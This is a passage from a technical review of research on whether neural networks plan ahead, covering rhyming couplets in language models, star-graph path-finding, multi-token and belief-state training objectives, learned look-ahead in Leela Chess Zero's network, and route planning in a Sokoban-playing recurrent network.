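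They then removed the steering but gave two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, the outputs those heads had produced under steering. In the four couplets tested, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the shift from one continuation to the other. Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affect the model's choice of words only at certain points, usually towards the end.

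The bird couplet had the highest figure, 93%, and the continuations differed four or five words before the end of the line. Information about the rhyme therefore influenced words well before the last one. But four couplets, chosen at points where steering had a large effect, can't show how often this happens. The heads account for how information reaches the middle of the line, but they don't show whether the model is preparing for a sound or following a meaning that came with it.

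### Universal or rare?

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even Qwen-3 14B seldom plans several tokens ahead. Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so much of the disagreement comes from how they test for planning.

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
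|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B |
| What they changed | Features for particular words | Average difference between rhyme groups | Features for sounds | Hidden states, replaced with those from another prompt |
| Where | Line break | Last word of the first line or line break | End of the first line | Last word and line break, separately |
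| Effect on the rhyme | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases | New rhyme about as common as normal rhymes in most models | New rhyme in about 40% of lines at 14B | At the line break, 63% in Gemma-3-27B and little in the others |
| Test of the words in between | Traced one word and rewrote whole lines | Last word supplied again without the first line | Last word supplied again with the first line and steering | None |
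| Result of that test | Words adapted in the published examples | Better than chance in all models | Little sign of adaptation | – |

A sign of the rhyme is easy to find at the end of the first line, because the word to rhyme with is there. Both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen count the effect of an intervention at that position as evidence of forward planning. Almost any model that can rhyme will meet that standard, since it has to get the sound from the first line. If forward planning instead requires an effect at the line break, only Haiku and the two larger Gemma models clearly qualify.

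The tests of the words in between also measure different things. If a line without its context led to the right group of rhymes 15% of the time, when chance is 5%, Maar and colleagues would count this as evidence of backward planning. But when the model also has information about the target rhyme, it might succeed just as often after a completely neutral line, and then Hanna and Ameisen would find no evidence of it. Both results could be correct if the words in between contain hints about the rhyme that the model doesn't need in order to reach it.

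Hanna and Ameisen's test also has a weakness. Their steering produced the new rhyme only 40% of the time, and their automatic search missed some of the relevant features. If the new rhyme usually failed to appear because the steering was incomplete, better preparation in the words before it might have made little difference. Running both tests on the same lines, with the same intervention at the line break, would help settle this. Maar and colleagues came closest to doing so in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where steering at the line break gave results on their own test comparable to steering at the last word.

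Even these results concern groups of rhymes, whereas Lindsey and colleagues showed that swapping one word for another within a group changed the line. Maar and colleagues tried something similar with "night" and "light". They calculated a steering direction from prompts that strongly suggested one of the words, and applied it at the line break. Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. On this evidence, Gemma3 27B is the closest open counterpart to Haiku, but its plans seem to be less specific.

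### Size, tuning and newer models

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break. Gemma2 9B uses it, while Llama-3.1-70B hardly does. Ma and Rui don't know what makes Gemma-3-27B different. It could be the architecture or the training data, but they tested too few kinds of model to tell which.

Instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on most of Maar and colleagues' measures of planning. They also rhymed better, and all the measures rose with rhyming ability. Tuning may therefore teach a model to prepare for rhymes, or may mainly help the model recognise that a prompt calls for a couplet. The prompt does matter for base models. Jacopin found that Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time when an example couplet came first.

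The base models' results on the regeneration test suggest that next-token prediction can produce some preparation, if the test does measure preparation. Haiku's planning may come from next-token prediction or from its later training, since Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished model.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no comparable public study of rhyme in a newer Claude model or in any GPT or Gemini model. Haiku dates from October 2024, and much more capable models have replaced it. If planning for specific words increases with ability, as the results for Gemma suggest it might, newer models may do it more often and over longer distances.

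## Finding a path through a graph

In some tasks a model can't recover from a wrong first word, whereas a model that improvises a couplet can still find a rhyme at the end of the line. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a very simple task of this kind in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The models they trained on it by next-token prediction chose the first step no better than chance.

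### One hard step

In a star graph, several arms lead out from a start node. Each arm is a chain of nodes, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The model reads a list of connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 5 and the connections are

8→5, 4→9, 2→7, 4→1, 9→2, 1→8.

One arm is 4, 9, 2, 7 and the other is 4, 1, 8, 5, so the model should write 4, 1, 8, 5.

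To write 4, the model only has to copy the start. It then has to choose between 9 and 1, and the right choice depends on nodes it will write later. The choice is easy to work out backwards from 5, because only 8 leads to 5 and only 1 leads to 8. After this choice, teacher forcing makes the rest of the path much easier, since the model always receives the correct nodes so far.

| Path so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
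|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Trace the arm back from 5 |
| 4, 1 | 8 | Find the connection that starts at 1 |
| 4, 1, 8 | 5 | Find the connection that starts at 8 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the single lookup in the last two rows the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Models learn this shortcut quickly, and the losses on 8 and 5 then fall almost to zero. A model that guesses between 9 and 1 still has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that step.

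The remaining loss does reward look-ahead, because a model can lower it on new graphs only by working out which arm leads to the goal. But gradient descent needs small improvements to follow. If a model traces the arm back but gets one lookup wrong, it arrives at an arbitrary node and does no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training may then have to search through every combination of operations. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations.

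*The Belief State Transformer* proves a related result. Once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right first step is at least as hard as learning parity, that is, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Ignoring even one bit makes the answer no better than chance, so partial solutions are useless, and gradient descent is notoriously bad at such problems. The paper notes that transformers can represent a solution to the star graph, so the failure lies in learning it.

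The off-diagonal terms that Wu and colleagues described, which reward preparation, don't help either. The shortcut has already removed the later losses, so these terms have almost no effect.

### Reversing the path and hiding the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They also changed the training in three ways. First, they reversed the path, so that the model wrote it from goal to start and each step took a single lookup. Second, they removed teacher forcing by replacing the correct path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Third, they trained a model to predict only the first step. The table gives the percentages for GPT-2 Large, which had been pretrained on ordinary text.

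| Arms | Nodes on the path, with the start | Guessing an arm | Normal training | Reversed path | No teacher forcing | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

The researchers checked that normal training had taught the shortcut by starting models down a randomly chosen arm. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

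Removing teacher forcing also removes the shortcut, and the model learned the whole task on some graphs. It became accurate on the later nodes first, as we would expect if it worked back from the goal. But this training is much harder, and the zeros in the table mark cases where the model could not fit even its training data. A smaller transformer trained from scratch this way learned the task only on the smallest graph, and Mamba, a recurrent network, did not learn it on any graph.

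In the last column, GPT-2 Large still guessed when the first step was its only target and there was no shortcut to learn. This rules out the explanation that a model could have learned the first step if it had never learned the shortcut. The first step is hard to learn alone, and the later nodes help only if the model has to work them out from the graph. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the shortcut as absorbing the training signal from all but one token.

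### Where next-token training succeeds

Bachmann and Nagarajan list several exceptions. If the path has only three nodes, the first step is the node just before the goal, so one lookup finds it. Tracing an arm repeats the same operation, so a model with a bias towards repetition needs to discover that operation only once. Pretraining on worked examples could also help. They suspect that similar failures affect story writing, where an author may need to know the resolution before writing the conflict. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text has the problem.

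The success with reversed paths also suggests that a model could avoid the failure by writing the path backwards in its reasoning before it answers. Results on the star graph are therefore evidence about what models learn to compute in their hidden states, but much weaker evidence about which problems a current reasoning model can solve.

The star task is unusual because it has only one hard step. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the star with a binary tree, where every node on the way to the goal has two branches. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the shortcut fails. Normal training had stayed at 50% accuracy on two-armed stars regardless of the amount of data, but its accuracy on trees improved with more data and with larger models.

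This makes sense if the choices near the goal help a model learn the earlier ones. Choosing a branch just before the goal requires one lookup, the choice before that requires two, and so on. A tree thus gives a model intermediate problems to learn in order. In a star, the model solves all of these intermediate problems with the shortcut before it can learn anything from them.

### Measuring shared information

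In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared what hidden states contain in different tasks. They compressed the hidden states without using the later text as a target, so a probe could not make the inference in the model's place.

Their encoder turns the hidden states over a whole prompt, in every layer except the last, into one of 256 codes. A decoder tries to reconstruct the hidden states from the code, and training both networks together favours codes that preserve as much as possible. A separate pair of networks gives one of 64 codes to the final hidden state behind each token of the answer, which determines the model's choice of that token. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information,

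$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one reveals nothing about the other, and one bit if each code has two equally likely values and they always match. On artificial data with known mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly.

The researchers trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on two kinds of task, one of which was continuing sentences from an artificial grammar with mostly local rules. On this task, the information in the prompt's encoding about the model's decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. A larger model gave the same result.

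The other task was path-finding, with graphs less regular than Bachmann and Nagarajan's. Each graph had two correct paths, one or two decoy arms that did not lead to the goal, and short side branches. A correct path had either two or four nodes between the start and the goal. Here the prompt's code stayed highly informative about the nodes along the path, and on short paths it was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

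However, the measure depends heavily on the compression. If a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt determines the entire answer, so the full hidden states contain complete information about every later decision in both the grammar and graph tasks. The researchers measured how much of this information survives in the codes. For short paths, the encoder reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original. The decline in the grammar task may be partly because later decisions depend on details that the codes leave out.

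### The path not taken

Each graph had two correct paths, so the researchers could also test whether the prompt's hidden states carried information about the path the model didn't write. They looked only at graphs the model had solved, and divided the mutual information for the unused correct path by that for a decoy. With next-token training, the ratio was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones, so the code carried more information about the unused path than about the decoy in both cases.

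These ratios don't measure how much the model plans. A ratio of 7.6 can come from 0.76 and 0.10 bits, or from 0.0076 and 0.001 bits. The two figures also don't show that the model considers alternatives five times less on long paths, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculated them differently. For short paths, they compressed each whole path into one of 512 codes. For long paths, they measured the information about each node separately and took the average, which misses any information that depends on a combination of nodes. They compare mutual information only within one setting.

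The unused path might also be better represented simply because tracing back from the goal leads to both correct paths and never to a decoy. A model that finds its answer this way would compute something about the unused path as a by-product, without comparing the two. Sion found no clear trace of a rejected route in the hidden state just before an answer, but the codes here summarise every position in the prompt, so the two results are compatible.

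### Predicting several tokens at once

Training can also require look-ahead directly. In multi-token prediction, as Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, a model has n output heads on top of shared layers, and each head predicts a token at a different distance. The loss becomes

$$L_n=-\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(w_{t+i}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t).$$

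When n = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. For larger n, the additional terms train the hidden state at position t to help predict tokens up to n places ahead. After training, the model can generate text with the next-token head alone.

In the small example, a model with three heads has to predict 1, 8 and 5 as soon as it reaches the start node. Predicting 5 means copying the goal, predicting 8 takes one lookup, and predicting 1 takes a second lookup. The shortcut doesn't help the model predict 8 here, because it has not yet received the 1. The extra losses therefore provide the intermediate problems that normal training lacks.

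Huang and colleagues found that training a model to predict one extra token was enough to solve graphs with two arms and five-node paths. With 500,000 training graphs, the two-token model solved every test graph, while the next-token model still did no better than guessing. To explain this, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on three-node paths, where the extra target is the goal. That target trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then learn to find the node that leads there. With next-token training, a single loss has to train both layers at once, and the simplified model failed.

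This theory covers a case that Bachmann and Nagarajan expected an ordinary transformer to learn easily, so the failure may be partly due to the theory's simplifications. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms. Multi-token training also did better than normal training on most of their binary trees, which had no shortcut to remove.

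The benefit varied a lot between tasks. In 3-SAT, a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with seven-token training. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained two-token models on their graphs and compared the hidden states.

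| | Next-token training | Two-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on short paths | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on long paths | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Unused path relative to decoy, short paths | 7.60 | 6.29 |
| Unused path relative to decoy, long paths | 1.45 | 1.82 |

On long paths, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.85, but the internal measures changed only modestly. Information about later nodes became slightly more even along the path, and the ratio rose to 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. On short paths, both accuracy and the ratio fell. The researchers conclude that there are "no consistent differences" between the two kinds of training.

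Two of the three main arms in each long graph are correct, so a model that picked one at random and followed it perfectly would score 0.67. The next-token model's accuracy of 0.60 is consistent with choosing the arm at random, while the two-token model clearly did better than that. If the measures barely distinguish these models, they are a poor guide to how well a model plans. On short paths, picking an arm at random would solve at most half the graphs, so the next-token model's score of 0.92 is good evidence that its training produced look-ahead there. The short distance, the side branches that weaken the shortcut and the 16 million training examples may all have helped.

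### Multi-token prediction in language models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on code. The largest multi-token model solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a next-token model of the same size. Small models did worse when trained to predict several tokens. In seven-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text, predicting two tokens made no difference to multiple-choice scores and predicting four lowered them slightly, although both improved summaries. The extra heads can also draft several tokens for the main head to check at once, which made a four-token model generate text up to three times faster.

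Their explanation resembles the star graph problem. Some tokens, such as the first step of a path, determine much of what follows. Until the model has seen such a token, the tokens after it are hard to predict too, and with several heads each of them adds to the loss. In a simplified case with n heads, a decisive token gets a weight of n(n + 1)/2 and an unimportant one gets n, so with four heads the weights are 10 and 4.

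But some of the benefit may have little to do with planning. Among models with up to 30 million parameters, those trained to predict the next two tokens were much better at completing a name that had already appeared in a story. This advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters, when next-token models also learned to do it. The extra loss apparently made a useful circuit easier to learn.

Large commercial models have adopted multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues mention DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that makes its extra predictions in sequence instead of in parallel. According to *L-MTP* (2025), which extends the method to non-adjacent tokens, companies have used multi-token prediction both to make training more efficient and to encourage planning.

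### Keeping what the future depends on

A model that predicts each later token separately can miss how those tokens depend on one another. In the exclusive-or process, the first bit determines whether the next two bits match but gives no information about either one alone. After seeing the first bit, a multi-token model could therefore assign the correct probabilities to each of the next two bits even if its final hidden state no longer contained the first. *The Belief State Transformer* proves more generally that perfect multi-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state.

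The paper's own method adds a second encoder that reads the text backwards. Let F_t be the summary of the text up to position t, and B_{t+k} the summary of the text from position t + k onwards. The loss for each such pair is

$$-\log p(w_{t+1}\mid F_t,B_{t+k})-\log q(w_{t+k-1}\mid F_t,B_{t+k}).$$

The model predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. In the exclusive-or process, suppose the ending starts with the third bit. The model can compute the missing second bit only if F_t still contains the first, so the loss now rewards keeping that first bit. When the model generates text on its own, it uses an empty ending and no longer needs the backward encoder.

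The Belief State Transformer solved star graphs of three sizes: two arms with 5 nodes on the path, two arms with 20, and five arms with 5. Next-token training did no better than guessing on any of them, and a multi-token baseline without teacher forcing solved only the smallest. Removing either the backward encoder or the loss for predicting the previous token reduced the Belief State Transformer to guessing.

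Teoh and colleagues later tested the method on harder graphs, using a fixed set of 200,000 examples, and it began to fail on graphs with seven arms and seven nodes on the path. Training also takes a lot of computation, because each text yields a loss for every pair of beginning and ending, so they left the method out of their largest experiments.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh and colleagues' own method trains a small network g to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token,

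$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,w_{t+1}).$$

They add two terms to the next-token loss. One penalises the distance between the predicted state and the real h_{t+1}, and the other penalises differences between the next-token probabilities that the two states produce. A stop-gradient on the real state prevents training from making that state easier to predict, so the current state has to hold the information the prediction needs. In the exclusive-or process, g receives the second bit and has to produce a state that determines the third bit, which is possible only if h_t contains the first bit.

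This method solved nearly all the graphs of each size that Teoh and colleagues tried, including those with seven arms. In their version of Countdown, next-token training scored 33%. With one extra step of look-ahead, multi-token prediction scored 39% and predicting the next state scored 55%. With eight steps, they scored 57% and 59%, so most of the difference disappeared.

They also trained linear probes to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead from the hidden states of models trained on children's stories. Probes on the new model outperformed the others at long distances and matched those on the ordinary model for the next token. Probes on the multi-token models did worse on the next token, and their performance dropped sharply with distance. Training a model to predict a few later tokens evidently doesn't make all later text easier to predict from its hidden states.

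Another option is to predict a summary of the later text. Gloeckle and colleagues mention work by Jianyu Zhang in which a model also learned to predict which words would occur later, and this improved its language modelling. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such summaries in pretraining.

On ordinary text, the gains from predicting hidden states have been small so far. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Average accuracy on standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2% at best, and next-token predictions became slightly worse. Larger models might benefit more, as they did from multi-token prediction on code. The gains may also be small because most web text has few decisions like the first step in a star graph, which requires look-ahead that a model can't learn gradually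 from the next-token loss.

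## Networks trained on results: chess, Sokoban and reinforcement learning

Decisions like the first step in a star graph seem to be rare on web pages, but they are common in chess, where a player may give up a knight because of a move that becomes possible two turns later. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is very good at finding such sacrifices. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Leela's neural network works out the later moves or just recognises positions in which a sacrifice tends to work.

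The full engine combines the network with a search program that tries out continuations. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. A bot that plays directly from such probabilities has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site, far above the ratings of most amateurs.

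### What Leela's network learns to predict

A network can learn to play chess by predicting the next move in records of games, much as OthelloGPT learned from lists of Othello moves. Leela's network has different targets, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe in detail. The engine plays against itself. At each turn the search explores continuations from the current position, and it visits a move more often if the replies and counter-replies turn out well. One output of the network, the policy head, learns to match the share of visits that each move received. Another, the value head, learns to predict the result of the game. If N(m) is the number of visits to move m and r is the final result, the loss for a position s is, apart from any weighting of the two parts,

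$$L(s) = -\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'}N(m')}\,\log p(m\mid s)\;-\;\log v(r\mid s).$$

If the search visits a knight sacrifice 600 times and two quieter moves 150 and 50 times, the policy head's targets are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, whereas a game record would contain only the move played. The search produces these numbers by looking ahead, and the network is trained to reproduce them without searching. Game results affect the policy indirectly, because the value head learns from them and its predictions guide the search.

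This training is still a kind of imitation, with the same type of loss as next-token prediction. The version of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches run by an earlier network. Unlike in next-token prediction, the target for a single move already contains the outcome of a look-ahead.

Each position is also a separate training example, and this version of the network carries nothing over from one turn to the next. Training therefore cannot reward pre-caching between moves, where the network computes something now only because it will help on a later turn. If the network represents later moves, it must have learned to do so because this improves its answer for the current position, as knowing that "accountant" is coming improves the choice of "an". Such a representation also cannot directly cause the later move, because the network starts again from the new board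 on that turn.

### The squares of future moves

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the board's 64 squares and no attention mask, so every square can attend to every other. The final probability of a move depends only on the hidden states at the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also represent future moves at their starting and landing squares.

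They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each of which has a single winning line. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook's move is the third. The researchers kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

- a much smaller Leela network gave each of the winning player's moves a probability of at most 10%;
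- the full network gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This was usually because the reply captured a sacrificed piece.

For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that made the full network rate the winning move much lower but hardly affected the small network's output. They then copied the hidden state at one square from the altered board into the run on the original. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered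 square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

In early layers, the important square was the one where the boards differed. In the middle layers it was the third move's landing square, and in the last layers the first move's landing square. One attention head in layer 12 helps explain the shift from the third move's square to the first's. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight went from the first move's landing square to the third's, so it carried information from the later move to the earlier one. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

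Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook's, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information from the square where the rook would land to any square except the one it would leave. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while the same intervention on heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

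Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move. The probe took the first move's landing square from the network's own output and compared the hidden state there with those at the other squares. It was 92% accurate. The same probe on a network with random weights reached 15%, so most of the accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

The 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves and in which the replies are nearly forced, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. The selection also makes the result more convincing in one respect. The small network couldn't find the third move even when given the board position for that turn, so the move was not obvious.

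The patching results are harder to interpret in the puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. Most of the effects were weaker there, and zeroing the single attention weight had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The landing square of the opponent's reply also had little influence, although a step-by-step calculation would be expected to pass through it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

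The attention heads that follow a piece's movement from its future square suggest that the network learned something more general than a list of remembered combinations. A network that had only learned many patterns such as "a knight sacrifice on g6 works if a rook can reach h4" would also need information from h4 to choose the first move, even if it simulated nothing.

### Longer lines and alternatives

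In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to puzzles of up to seven moves. The seventh move, six turns ahead, is the starting player's fourth. A probe found its landing square with low accuracy, though more often than the same probe on a random network. The fifth move was easier to find, and patching its landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle.

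The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. A future move had the strongest influence when the two moves before it landed on one square and it landed on another, as when a player sacrifices a piece and then strikes elsewhere. This held both at moves one to three and at moves three to five, so the network seems to reuse the same mechanism at different distances. The head that Jenner and colleagues found in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles that ended in checkmate, and a different head in that layer seemed to take over in longer puzzles without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where all the landing squares differed, no single head had a strong effect when patched.

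Jenner and colleagues had tested only whether the network follows one line of play. Cruz selected 609 positions in which the network gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves, A and B, each with its own follow-up. Disturbing the landing square of B made the network favour A, and disturbing the landing square of the third move in B's line often did the same.

The probabilities add up to one, so anything that lowers B's probability will raise A's. But the experiment also shows that B's third move counted towards B and A's third move counted towards A, so the network uses what follows from both options. It doesn't show a separate step that compares the two lines, because the final layer turns scores into probabilities in any case. Cruz also says that the evidence can't settle whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

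### Finding the right move and playing another

Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it doesn't always play the move it has found. Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy head to the hidden states after each layer to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another.

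They used the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In every forgotten puzzle, the network could play the rest of the winning line once given the first move. Of the winning first moves, 77.9% were captures and 76.9% were checks, and 87.3% of the lines involved a sacrifice. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

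The look-ahead itself appeared normal. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe found the third move with 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Zeroing the single attention weight from the third move's square to the first move's square reduced this to 1.0%, so the 5.8% depended on the look-ahead.

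Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They measured how each layer's preferred moves would change features such as the safety of the player's own king, and found a shift from attack to safety late in the network. To counter this shift, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

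The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In those cases, it can't simply have uncovered a solution that the last layers were suppressing. The solution to a puzzle is usually a bold move, so making a network favor bold moves will solve some puzzles regardless of what the network has calculated. This weakens the steering result as evidence for a hidden solution, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from patching and probing.

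When the researchers ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training target did not cause the errors. Training produced the look-ahead but also a preference for safety that sometimes overrides it, because such positions are probably rare in self-play and the preference lowers the loss on more typical ones. The last layer does improve the network's choices on the solved puzzles.

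### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela learned from a program that searches. Researchers have used Sokoban to test whether look-ahead can develop without that kind of training. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner without a target makes the level unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network by trial and error, with a reward of 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one and −0.1 for each step. This is model-free reinforcement learning, meaning the network had no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure. Its architecture, called DRC, has three layers that run three times before each action. The hidden state has a separate set of numbers for each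 square of the grid. It carries over to the next step, so this network, unlike Leela's, can keep a plan from one move to the next.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network. They checked whether it represents the direction from which the player will next step onto each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Linear probes that received only a square's 32 numbers from one layer predicted both far better than probes that received the board itself. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

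They then tried to change the network's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for moving onto the long route at the start of that route. They counted a success only if the network completed the level by the long route.

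| What they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route and the network had to produce the rest, which tests planning better than forcing each move would. The random directions were surprisingly effective on the player's route, though their success varied greatly between random sets. The levels were simple ones that the researchers had made by hand.

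Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. Changing its reading at a box's current square made the box move in the new direction 49.3% of the time on average. Many failures involved directions that would have ruined the level, which the network seemed to resist. The success rate was 82.5% under a looser measure, which required only that at least one of the three alternative directions work without causing an obvious dead end. Under the same measure, the probe for the player's own route had little effect, with a success rate of 20.7%.

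This low figure seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success in changing the player's route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for the difference in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The representation of the player's route matters only while the player isn't pushing a box, but their tests also included moments when the player was pushing one. The probe had also given weight to numbers that merely correlate with the route. When they changed the relevant numbers directly, the rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%.

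### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The 2025 paper explains the mechanism in more detail than any study of a language model has. At each square, certain numbers in the network's hidden state stand for one direction of movement. If the number for "right" is high at some square, the network will push a box to the right when the box gets there. Taufeeque and colleagues found 59 sets of these numbers, which they call path channels, each with one number for every square. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

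The network builds a route in the following way:

1. It activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Its weights copy this activity to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the pieces meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route that leads into them and removes it.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

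In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active in the network at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. Later findings partly change that conclusion, because rival routes do exist and compete. But the strength of a route doesn't seem to represent the reward it would bring. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, yet the network's activity doesn't encode how long a route is. The network usually takes the shorter route because the pieces of that route connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer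 of two routes. They regard the network as a mesa-optimiser (a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal process) whose goal differs slightly from its reward.

The architecture makes this kind of planning unusually easy to learn because the same weights apply at every square, each square has its own place in the hidden state, and the repeated passes give activity time to spread. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without repeated passes and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

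### What extra thinking time does

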